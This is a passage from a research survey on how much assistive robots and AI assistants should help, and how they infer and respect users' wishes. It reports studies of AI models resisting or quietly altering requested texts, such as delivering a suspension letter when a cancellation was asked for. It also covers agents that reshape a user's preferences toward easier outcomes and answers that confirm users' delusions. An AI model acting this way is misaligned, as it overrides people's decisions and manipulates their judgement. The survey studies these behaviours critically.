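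In the kitchen, a version of this rule would let the person do any step they reach for, unless that lowers the score too much. If the robot does everything that follows, letting the person fill the machine or press start lowers the score by 1 point compared with the robot doing that step. Letting them try the jar lowers it by 7.4 points, because they usually fail and the task ends. Any tolerated loss between 1 and 7.4 points therefore produces bottleneck help without a bonus for taking part. The lower limit is the same 1 point as before, because the rule still has to allow for the extra minute. The rule also treats every command as a wish to act, so a person who reaches for the machine out of habit but would rather sit down ends up making the coffee.

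DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming to Assist*, put a price on interference instead. Their assistant helps a simulated racing driver by adding its own steering and throttle commands to the driver's. At each step it loses points according to the size of its action:

penalty = √(steering² + throttle²)

The assistant loses 0.5 points for correcting the steering by 0.3 and the throttle by 0.4 at the same time. It also loses points for collisions and for leaving the track, and gains points for reaching the finish. Finally, it infers what the driver wants to do, such as overtake a rival or stay behind, or keep to the rival's left or right. It then earns the reward that an expert with the same intention would expect in that situation.

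The researchers stopped the drivers' training early so that the drivers would still make mistakes, then tested the assistant with them. On a 960-metre section with sharp bends, the assistant increased progress along the track by an average of 72 (presumably metres) for drivers who wanted to overtake and 61 for those who wanted to stay behind. A baseline assistant that did not infer intentions reduced progress by 11 and 21, respectively.

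The intention-reading assistant clearly helped drivers get further along the track, but the evidence that it helped them race the way they wanted is weaker. Across two sections of track and four intentions, drivers with the assistant made more progress in seven of the eight cases but scored higher on their own objective in only four. Each figure is an average over just five drivers, and most of the changes are small compared with the spread, so the assistant may have had no real effect on the drivers' objectives in several cases.

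The size of an action is also a poor measure of how much it interferes. Suppose a driver comes up behind a rival and drifts slightly to the left. A correction of 0.1 at each of ten steps might send the car past on the right, for a total penalty of 1 point. Keeping the car steady through a long bend might take a correction of 0.3 at each of 100 steps, for a total penalty of 30 points, but it leaves every decision to the driver. The penalty would discourage the second kind of help far more than the first.

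In this design, only the inferred intention protects the driver's choice of side. If the assistant misreads that intention early on, the penalty does little to stop a small push the wrong way. The baseline assistant gives an idea of the result. It pushed drivers who wanted to race on a particular side of the rival to stay behind instead, apparently to avoid collisions. They got further along the track but failed to overtake.

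The problem is worse in household tasks, because there is no natural way to measure the size of many steps. Pressing a start button takes much less force than opening a jar, but it may be the step a person most wants to do.

### When a person will not trade

Designers who use a weighted sum assume that a person can compare any two kinds of help, and that enough of one good thing can make up for losing another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that both assumptions can fail.

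They begin with a person who cares about two things and has no fixed way to trade one off against the other. In the coffee task, these could be getting coffee quickly and taking part in making it. Takeover is better for speed, and bottleneck help is better for taking part. The person may be unable to say which is better overall, in which case their preferences are incomplete.

A person pressed to choose may weigh the two considerations differently from one day to the next. Benavoli and colleagues model this by drawing a new weight at random for every choice. If one option is better in both respects, as bottleneck help is when compared with an idle robot, the person always chooses it, whatever the weight. If each option is better in one respect, the choice can change with the weight.

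A robot that assumes a single fixed weight will see these flips as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues analyze a game in which the robot can carry out its plan, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. They show that leaving the decision to the person is never the robot's best choice if the person seems to make mistakes and the robot is certain about what the person wants. Forcing people to compare things they find incomparable can therefore lead a robot to overrule them.

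One proposal is to let the person answer that neither option is better. The robot then keeps a separate score for each thing the person cares about, and prefers one option to another only if it is better on these scores taken together, for example at least as good on each and better on one. In the coffee task, this rules out the idle helper, which is worse than bottleneck help in both respects. But this rule can't rank bottleneck help against takeover, the comparison that matters here.

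This result is reasonable but hard to apply to a robot in a kitchen. If the robot doesn't act, the person is left with a jar they can't open, so the robot still needs a default or has to ask. Benavoli and colleagues expect that a robot with several scores to estimate will be less certain and will leave decisions to the person more often. That protects the person's say in what happens, but frequent questions can become a burden.

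Another, simpler explanation for choices that flip is that the person's preferences are complete but depend on something the robot can't see, such as whether the person is late for work. In that case, the robot should learn about those circumstances. A record of choices alone may not be enough to tell the two explanations apart. The argument is also theoretical, with no data from people choosing between kinds of help.

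The second assumption fails when someone refuses to trade at all. A person might insist on buttoning their own shirt, however much time a helper could save. A bonus can guarantee this only if it is larger than any possible saving. Savings can add up over many tasks, so no fixed bonus is sure to be large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every plan that leaves the buttons to the person then has infinite value, and the robot can no longer rank a quick plan above a slow one.

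Benavoli and colleagues suggest a lexicographic order, in which the robot compares plans by the most important consideration first and uses the next one only to break a tie. Every plan that respects the wish about the buttons ranks above every plan that doesn't, and the robot can still choose the fastest plan that respects it.

Ranking one goal strictly above another can lead to absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must above all avoid killing anyone. The robot may refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Something similar could happen with help at home. If the robot never fails and puts certain success first, it takes over filling the machine from a person who does it correctly 999 times out of 1,000. If it puts the person's participation first, it leaves the step to them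 even on a day when they need an hour to do it.

They themselves give strict priority to an instruction to shut down, which they consider suitable because it is fairly clear and its consequences are easy to plan for. An explicit request such as "leave the buttons to me" is similar in this respect. A wish that the robot has only guessed from a few gestures is much less clear, and giving it absolute priority would make a wrong guess very harmful.

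## Inferring how much help a particular person wants

A robot that earns a bonus of w points for each step the person does needs a value of w for the person it is helping. In the coffee task, bottleneck help scores higher than takeover when w is above 1. Two people with equally weak hands may have values of w on opposite sides of that threshold, so the robot has to estimate w from what each person does, asks for and objects to.

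### Updating on a single gesture

Bayes' rule turns behaviour into a new probability for each value of w:

P(w | behaviour) = P(behaviour | w) × P(w) / P(behaviour)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gives to a value of w before it has seen any behaviour. P(behaviour | w) is the likelihood, meaning how often someone with that w would act this way. Dividing by P(behaviour), the overall chance of seeing the behaviour, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

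Suppose w is either 0 or 2, and the robot initially assigns probability 0.3 to w = 2. The expected w is then 0.6. Bottleneck help returns 5 + 2w, so its expected return is 6.2. This is less than the 7 expected from takeover, so the robot plans to take over.

The robot then sees the person fill the machine slowly. If slowness is equally likely under both values of w, the two likelihoods cancel and the probability stays at 0.3, even if the robot sees this on ten mornings.

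Next, the robot reaches for the machine and the person waves it away. Say this happens with probability 0.8 if w is 2 and 0.1 if w is 0. Then the probability that w is 2 rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The expected w rises from 0.6 to 1.55, past the threshold. Bottleneck help now has an expected return of 8.1, so one wave is enough to change what the robot does.

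This result depends heavily on the 0.1 chance that someone who doesn't want to take part waves the robot away anyway. People also wave a robot away because it startled them or blocked the sink. If that chance were 0.4, a single wave would raise the probability that the person wants to take part only to 0.46 and the expected w to 0.92, and the robot would still take over. A clumsy robot therefore needs more objections before it can conclude that someone wants to do the work.

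Experimenters can avoid this problem by specifying in advance what a gesture means. In one condition of an assembly experiment described in *How to be Helpful?* (2017), experimenters told participants to prefer that the robot not hold parts while they were screwing, and to send it an error signal if it did. The robot could therefore safely interpret the signal as an objection to holding parts. People at home get no such instructions, and they may have no settled preference to signal because they are still learning what they like, a case that *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models.

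### Slow because the step is hard, or because it is enjoyable

Someone who takes two minutes to fill the coffee machine may have stiff fingers, or may like the smell of the coffee and be in no hurry. A robot that treats slowness as a sign of difficulty will step in for both, taking away the part of the morning the second person enjoys. If it instead assumes that slow people are enjoying themselves, it will stand by while the first person struggles. Both explanations can also be true of the same person, as with the person who regards filling the machine as exercise.

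*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) treats a person's preferences and skill as two unknowns that both affect their behaviour. Less skilled people more often act against their own preferences by mistake, and a robot that ignores skill will interpret some of those mistakes as preferences. In the kitchen, spilled coffee and repeated attempts are mainly evidence about skill. Whether the person accepts an offer of help is better evidence about w, especially if they do the step well without it.

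Designers often calculate the likelihood of such a choice from a model of a person who usually, though not always, picks the better option:

P(choice | w) = exp(β × R(choice; w)) / Σ exp(β × R(option; w))

The sum runs over all the options the robot believes the person had, R is the value of an option to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Suppose the robot offers to fill the machine. Doing it alone takes the person one extra minute, which subtracts one point, and earns w points, so it is worth w − 1 points more than accepting. With β = 1, a person with w = 2 declines the offer with probability 0.73, and a person with w = 0 declines with probability 0.27. One refusal raises the probability that w is 2 from 0.3 to 0.54. If the person chooses more erratically, with β = 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.34.

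The list of options in the sum matters as much as β. A person with only one option takes it with probability 1, so the choice carries no information about w. The weak-gripped person asks for help with the jar every morning because they can hardly open it. A robot that assumes they could have opened it themselves may infer that they dislike making coffee, and take over the other two steps as well.

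According to Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, assistive robots commonly and mistakenly assume that a user can demonstrate anything, so they copy what a disabled or inexperienced person managed to show instead of what the person meant. Their robot compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives. They prove that underestimating a person's options has a better worst case than overestimating them. In simulations and a user study, their robot was better at working out what people wanted.

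The same caution is less safe when the robot is deciding who should do a step. If it assumes the person had few options, it learns little from each of their choices and stays close to its prior. With a prior of 0.3 on w = 2, it keeps taking over.

### Learning from requests

Requests are clearer than gestures, and they come with a natural comparison, namely the things the person did without asking. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, use this contrast to interpret vague requests such as "help me with the laundry". Their system works as follows:

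1. A model that interprets images and text rates each task the person does alone on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down, strength and memory. It rates the tasks the person asks the robot to do in the same way.
2. A simple statistical classifier learns from the past seven days which demands go with asking for help. Tasks done alone get the label 0 and requested tasks the label 1.
3. When a vague request arrives, the model proposes ten tasks and scores how well each fits the situation and the person's recent activity.
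4. The system multiplies that score by the classifier's estimate that this person would want help with such a task. It then suggests the tasks with the highest products, and the person picks one.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on scripted videos of three users. The first asked for help with reaching high, the second with bending down and the third with lifting heavy things, and all three ended by asking for help with the laundry. The system's most frequent suggestion was to take a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer for the first user, pick a sock up from the floor for the second and fetch the detergent for the third. At least one of the top two suggestions both matched the user's pattern and helped to start the washer in 9 of 10 trials for the first user and in all 10 for each of the others. Without the classifier, neither suggestion matched the pattern in 7 of 10 trials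 for the first user and 6 of 10 for the third.

The system can learn a regular pattern within a week of observations. But the researchers wrote the patterns into the videos, and each pattern concerned a single physical demand. The 15 ratings do not include enjoyment. Someone might love heavy gardening but want a robot to carry equally heavy shopping, and the classifier could not tell the two tasks apart because their ratings would be similar. The system also avoids the harder decision of whether to help uninvited, because it acts only when the person asks.

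Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a robot learn from a person during shared tasks such as making pizza. According to Aliasghari and Nejat's summary, the robot watches the person do their own part to learn their preferred order of work and how many items they like to have in the shared space. It also uses direct feedback they give by pressing buttons. The order of work can matter a great deal to someone, but it doesn't show which steps they want to do themselves.

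### What a takeover hides

A robot that expects w to be 0.6 takes over. If it fills the machine before the person gets there, it sees neither a refusal nor the person doing the step, so it starts the next morning with the same probability of 0.3. It takes over again and may never find out that it was wrong.

The robot opens the jar under either policy, so it should pause before the second step to let the person object. The probability that the person waves to object is 0.31, and switching to bottleneck help then raises the expected return from 7 to 8.1. The chance to object is therefore worth about 0.31 × 1.1 = 0.34 points. Each minute reduces the return by 1 point, so the robot should wait up to about 20 seconds. If w stays the same from day to day, a longer pause is worthwhile because what the robot learns also improves its help on later mornings.

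As with the choice between tea and coffee, the robot pauses here only if it accounts for its uncertainty about w when it plans, instead of using only its best estimate.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose the robot pauses and the person does nothing. With the likelihoods above, silence has probability 0.2 if w is 2 and 0.9 if w is 0, so the probability of w = 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.09. Under the robot's model, the person is therefore fairly likely to be happy for it to take over. This inference is reasonable only if people who mind nearly always object and the person noticed that the robot was about to act.

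Silence is even weaker evidence of what a person wants once the robot has acted. If the robot has already filled the machine, the person would have to empty and refill it to do this step themselves. At 2 minutes for each, that would lose them 4 points, while doing the step is worth only 2 to a person with w = 2. They would leave the machine as it is and stay silent, as would a person with w = 0, so the robot should keep its probability at 0.3.

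*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested robots that move household objects without being asked, with a simulated user who had this kind of reluctance. Over several weeks in three simulated households, the robots tried to put objects where the person would need them next. A language model played the person and could leave an object where the robot had put it, put it back, or carry it to where it was needed. Its instructions were to keep its own effort low and to undo a move mainly when leaving the object would do harm, such as raw steak spoiling in a cabinet. A second, scripted user carried on with the day's plan and fetched displaced objects from wherever they were.

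The researchers compared their robot, GAP, with two earlier prediction methods (SLaTe-PRO and STREAK), a language model on its own, and a robot that knew the person's next moves. GAP infers the person's goals and learns how often the person builds on each kind of placement instead of undoing it. It also waits a while before repeating a placement the person has just rejected.

Net actions saved are the moves the person no longer had to make, minus the extra moves needed to undo the robot's work. Disturbed actions are those where the person had to fetch an object from an unexpected place. Both are percentages of the moves the person would have made alone.

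| Robot | Saved, adapting user | Disturbed, adapting user | Saved, scripted user | Disturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Robot that knows the next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With the adapting user, STREAK created far more work for the person than having no robot. Tests on recorded behaviour did not reveal this. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong moves and missed ones, STREAK scored 0.677 on recordings and 0.002 with the adapting user. Recordings can't show a person putting back things the robot moved, so they leave out the most important evidence here.

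Rejections also helped GAP learn. When the researchers trained it only on the person's own moves and the robot moves the person had accepted, it saved 14.3 percentage points less and disturbed 19.1 points more with the scripted user. They suspect that leaving out the mistakes made the training data less like the situations the robot later encountered.

GAP's success is much weaker evidence that people wanted the help. Someone who was looking forward to setting the table will still eat from a plate the robot put there, and GAP counts that as acceptance. The evaluation also gives every action the same cost, as the Minecraft study did. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that the cost of an action varies with enjoyment and physical ability, and they leave a fuller model to later work. They call for studies with real users, since all of their users were simulated.

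### One reward for everyone, or one for each user

Developers of language models have a similar problem with many more users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on the predicted rewards. A common formula for the prediction is

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Developers usually fit a single r to everyone's choices, which amounts to assuming one user with the average taste.

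Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time. One that gives each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A model that adapts to the person asking could satisfy both groups.

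Their alternative gives each user a separate reward:

r(A; user) = v₁φ₁(A) + v₂φ₂(A) + v₃φ₃(A) + …

Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and each v measures how much this user likes or dislikes that feature. The list of v's is the user vector. The bonus w in the coffee task could be one entry in such a vector. The model learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to name them. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the v's, so a few comparisons can be enough.

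The researchers tested this on 500 simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons per user, the model predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more helped only slightly. Two language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with 10 examples in the prompt. In a second test, existing reward models stood in for users. With 50 comparisons, the method matched or beat a shared reward in most cases, but each of these models had learned from a group of people, which probably smoothed out many individual differences.

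Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also model a user's reward as a weighted sum. With 10 responses from each user, their method produced personalised answers that human evaluators preferred to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the answers were equally good.

A model that needs only a few comparisons from each new user may still need many people in its training data. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far the model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. The bound goes to zero only as the number of raters grows, no matter how many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is smallest when each rater makes just one.

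### What the comparisons leave out

These methods could in principle learn how much weight a person gives to taking part, but only from data that reflect it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which also adapts a reward model to new users from a few examples, evaluates its method on two collections of human judgements. In PRISM, people talk with language models and judge which of several responses they prefer. In Reddit TLDR, they choose between two summaries of a post, and the method adapts to each new user from 50 of these choices.

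Someone who would rather write the summary themselves still has to choose one of the two. Suppose φ₃ is the share of the work the user does. It is 0 for both finished summaries, so the term v₃(0 − 0) drops out of r(A) − r(B), and we cannot learn v₃ from such comparisons, however many we collect.

Conversations may contain a little more information about how much help a user wants. If one response gives a hint and another gives the whole solution, they differ in φ₃. But a user could prefer the hint just because it is shorter, and the label records only which response the user preferred.

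Researchers can ask people about participation directly in interviews. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, went through 74 to 85 household tasks with each of five older adults. For each task, people said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them or leave it alone, and why. Agreement between them was low, with an average kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

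People's reasons distinguish wishes that otherwise look the same. One answer about mixing cake batter was "I'm particular about cooking and such, I'd rather do it myself." Another answer was that a robot shouldn't be at the stove because of the fire risk. Both mean that the robot should leave the task alone, but better safety features would change only the second. One respondent said of watering plants, "I like doing it myself," but wanted the robot to do it on busy weekdays and only give a reminder at weekends, so a single w for that task would be wrong for part of every week.

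The researchers used these answers to train a model for each person. GPT-4 first rates how well a task fits ideas such as "fragile" or "mundane", and a smaller network learns which ideas matter to the person, partly from the reasons they gave. With 40 pieces of feedback, the combined model predicted the preferred kind of help 16% more accurately than GPT-4 alone. A model therefore seems able to learn someone's participation preferences from a modest number of answers, although five people are too few to show how well this would work for others.

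The answers are also about imagined scenes, such as a robot about to pour oil into a pan. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, warns that what people say about abstract situations may not match what they prefer during the task. He argues for learning from people's natural behaviour and corrections while they work with the robot, partly because working together can change what they want.

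## Preferences that form and change during the interaction

A robot that estimates the bonus w from gestures and requests assumes that the person has a value of w, knows it and keeps it. Someone who has just come home after a hand operation may not fit any of these assumptions. They may not know yet whether they like filling the coffee machine with one good hand. They may enjoy it for a month and then tire of it. Or they may stop wanting to do it because a robot has done everything for several weeks.

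The standard assistance game leaves all of this out, because θ is fixed and the person knows it from the start.

### Finding out what one likes by trying it

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* describes a person who learns their own preferences from experience. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with different and unknown average payouts. The arms could stand for ways of arranging a desk, and the payouts for how well each one suits the person. Each round has three steps:

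1. The person asks for an arm, based on what earlier arms paid.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees the payout, but the robot doesn't.

The pair tries to keep its regret low. Regret here is the total shortfall compared with pulling the best arm every time:

regret = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + (μ* − μ₃) + …

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average payouts of the arms pulled in each round.

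If the person already knew what they liked and made only occasional mistakes, the robot could pull the arm they ask for most often. The researchers prove that with a person who is still learning, this rule can leave the pair permanently with the worse of two arms. In the kitchen, the person might spill coffee on their first morning home and ask the robot to fill the machine the next day. If the robot then fills it every morning, the person gets no new experience of filling it and has no reason to ask for anything else.

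A robot behaves differently when it allows for the person still learning their own preferences. In one version of the model, the robot starts each round by either pulling an arm or letting the person choose. Robots trained in this version first pulled all the arms about equally often, so that the person experienced each one. They then let the person choose and observed the choices, and finally kept to the arm the person seemed to favour. Robots trained with people who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage.

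The most surprising result is that a person who chooses badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the person follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift: ask for the same arm again if it gave 1, and for a random other arm if it gave 0. Someone who does this alone never settles on one arm, because even the best arm sometimes gives 0, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the robot can infer from each request exactly what reward the last arm gave, so it can learn which arm is best on the person's behalf.

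In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, people who followed this rule earned 3.75 points more with a robot than alone. Their regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Thompson sampling is a much better way to learn in the long run, but its random choices are hard to interpret, and people who used it gained only 0.60 points. Across a dozen strategies, regret with a robot was lower when the person's first five requests carried more information about the best arm (correlation of −0.82).

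A person who does better alone may be harder to assist, but this depends on the robot being able to override the person's request for an arm. Requesting a random arm does no harm if the robot can ignore the request. When the person's choices always took effect, as they do for someone filling a machine, win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage.

The robot also needs an accurate model of how people learn. When it assumed that a win-stay-lose-shift person already knew their preferences, that person earned 1.97 points less than with no help. All the people in these tests were simulated, and real people probably don't follow any of these learning rules exactly.

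### Help that fits the stage of a task

In this model, the person discovers a preference that already exists, because a slot machine has an average payout before anyone pulls the arm. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often construct their goals while they work. Someone who asks a language model for an essay may have only a topic, and would normally find their argument by making notes and trying out openings. If the language model replies with a polished essay, it chooses the argument for them. The researchers call this a Fantasia interaction, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and sleeps while it floods the room. They likewise object to assistance games on the grounds that users might not know their true reward function.

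Their proposed assistant would work in a loop:

1. It identifies the kind of task and the stages people usually go through, such as framing, outlining and drafting an essay.
2. It infers the user's present stage from how specific the request is and what the user has already produced.
3. It chooses an action that suits this stage. During framing it might ask for the main point or offer several angles, and during drafting it might write a section.
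4. It returns to step 2, and the user can correct it or go back to an earlier stage.

Asking questions helps the assistant find the right stage but tries the user's patience. The researchers therefore want it to minimise M + λC on average, where M is the harm from an unsuitable response, C is the burden of asking, and λ is a weight the developer chooses.

One of their measures for M, premature execution, adds up e × (1 − c) × B over the conversation. Here e is how firmly the assistant committed to one solution, c is how clear the user was about their goal at that point (both from 0 to 1), and B is how much revision followed. A full essay (e = 1) for an unclear user (c = 0.2) who then makes five revisions scores 4. If the user instead settles for the essay and hands it in unchanged, the score is 0, although the researchers consider settling for a poor result worse than having to revise. A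 separate measure, which compares the final text with the assistant's early suggestions, would flag this user, but it would also flag one who knew exactly what they wanted and got it.

The proposal gives users the most control early and hands more of the work to the assistant as the goal becomes clear, but people don't always want to share a task this way. Someone with a complete outline may be looking forward to writing the sentences. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that users differ in which stages they want to keep for themselves, and leave this to future work. They also concede that slowing down a user who asked for an essay can be paternalistic. Nobody has yet tested whether an assistant built this way would leave users better off.

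### Being held to an earlier wish

A robot that has watched someone for months has a better estimate of their preferences than a new robot, but it may also be slower to adjust when those preferences change. If, after those months, it gives w = 2 a probability of only 0.01 and the person then waves it away from the coffee machine, the probability rises only to about 0.07, compared with 0.77 in the earlier example. The robot carries on as if the wave were a mistake.

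In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied a related problem in language models. Six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex four months earlier. In some conversations, the executive stood by the decision, or wavered but came back to it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

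The models delivered the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always delivered it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked for an explanation first. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang tested wrote all 130 requested texts, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. Even when the models delivered the text, they made changes nobody requested in 71 of the 197 cases, such as adding an apology.

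The executive never said what had changed, so a careful human assistant might also have asked. The model's responses to a second scenario are harder to defend. A founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision, while 36 were emails that merely paused or delayed the plan to go public.

Yang then tested how such responses affect people. In an online experiment, 360 participants used what they believed was an AI assistant to write a letter supporting a fictional startup, but the assistant's replies were scripted. Later in the story, a major investor withdrew. All participants chose to withdraw too and asked for a cancellation letter, and the assistant responded in one of six ways.

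| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Finally preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Questions the decision, citing the person's earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Questions the decision without citing it | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Asks whether the person wants its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Openly resists, citing the earlier work | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
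| Writes a suspension letter instead | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

Some participants received a suspension letter, which kept the investment pending instead of ending it. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did participants who received the letter they had asked for. They could request changes, but most sent the letter as it was.

It is less clear how many of them acted against their own wishes. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension. The other 11, who still said they wanted to cancel, are the clearest failures. The experiment can't show whether the 34 changed their minds before sending the letter or adopted its position later. Even with the compliant assistant, 43.3% came to prefer suspension, so many probably had no firm wish to cancel in the first place.

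An assistant that always follows the latest instruction can override an earlier one that the person still wants it to follow. Yang also collected public accounts of people's experiences with AI assistants. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn the architecture independently told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had explicitly asked the assistant to protect this participation preference from their own later requests. Without such an instruction, the assistant has to guess which wish to follow.

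### Whose wishes count when help changes them

The choice becomes harder when the agent itself can cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that θ can change at every step, partly in response to what the agent does. θ now stands for anything in the person's mind that affects their judgement, including beliefs and moods. Each version of the person can judge every step, so a designer has to decide whose judgement to add up:

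- before: the agent maximises the sum of R(step; θ₀), where θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start;
- during: it maximises the sum of R(step; θₜ), where θₜ is their state of mind at that step;
- after: it maximises the sum of R(step; θ_H), where θ_H is their state of mind at the end.

The coffee task shows how much this matters. Take the version in which the robot loses w points for each step it does that the person could have done. Bottleneck help then earns 5 points a morning and takeover earns 7 − 2w. The person starts with w = 2. After five mornings of takeover, they have got used to it, and w drops to 0 for good. Over 30 mornings, the totals are:

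| Whose wish counts | Bottleneck help | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 90 |
| During | 150 | 190 |
| After | 150 | 210 |

If the wish during help counts, the robot accepts 3 points on each of the first five mornings to earn 7 on every later one. This gives a higher total over any period longer than ten mornings. If only the final wish counts, the early objections do not count.

A bonus for the person's own steps instead gives the robot a reason to preserve the person's wish to take part, because bottleneck help earns 5 + 2w, or 9 points, as long as the person still cares about taking part. But the robot also gains by persuading someone who doesn't care to start caring, which raises its return from 7 to 9. Someone who was happy to be served coffee may not welcome being persuaded.

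Carroll and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong with each answer. Judging help by what the person wants while receiving it can justify turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy theories earns a reward of −100, but he then comes to like them, and each later exposure earns +100. They think recommender systems trained on clicks come close to judging help this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

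An assistant judged by the user's final preferences can succeed by changing those preferences. For example, Alice asks for help with eating healthily, but her assistant instead soothes her worries about her health until she is content with fast food, because that is easier. She approves of the result at the end, though she would have been horrified by it at the start.

Judging an agent by the person's initial wishes can lock people into a view they would have outgrown, even though it seems safer. If someone wants no part in making coffee in the first week after a hand operation, the agent would still take over once the hand had healed. This approach can even make people miserable. If Derek's great ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike the life once he had it, an agent that follows his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

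Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives. A robot that plans only ten mornings ahead gains nothing by weakening the person's wish to fill the machine. But short planning also leaves out harm that develops slowly, as when a recommender shows clickbait that gets a click today but loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious. Their most careful proposal accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as an agent that does nothing. It then discards any policy if another is better for some versions and no worse for the rest. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. In the kitchen, bottleneck help earns 150 under either value of w, takeover earns 90 or 210, and the idle helper earns −24. Both kinds of active help therefore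 qualify, and each is better for one version of the person. The rule excludes the idle helper but doesn't determine who should fill the machine.

A defender of assistance games could include the person's changing state of mind in the description of the environment. This is mathematically possible, but the designer must still choose which state of mind to judge the result by. The rewards and probabilities alone can't settle that choice. An agent that gradually brings a patient to enjoy hand exercises could have exactly the same ones as the agent that converts Bob, yet most people would welcome the first and object to the second. Adding the missing variable therefore doesn't fully answer the objection to a fixed reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that agents might also need to represent people's wishes about how their own wishes change, which their model can express only indirectly.

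### Approval now and regret later

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers, so it matters whether people approve of help that weakens their own judgement. Researchers led by a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for evidence in real conversations (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026). *Who's in Charge?* calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For actions, a conversation counts as having this potential when a person hands over decisions or messages that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

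Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential from none to severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI confirms delusions or supplies invented information, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

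The researchers measured approval in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted against their values. Some users had sent messages the AI drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false and acted on it, approval was above average, probably because they hadn't noticed.

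This is good evidence that an assistant can't learn from a thumbs up whether it has taken over too much. It is weaker evidence that users prefer to give up their own judgement, because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more restrained answer. People may also want to hand over a decision and be right to do so, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference need not be harmful.

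They also tested the preference model, which is the reward model in this kind of training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. This selection left the rate of disempowering answers about the same, so the reward did little to encourage or discourage them.

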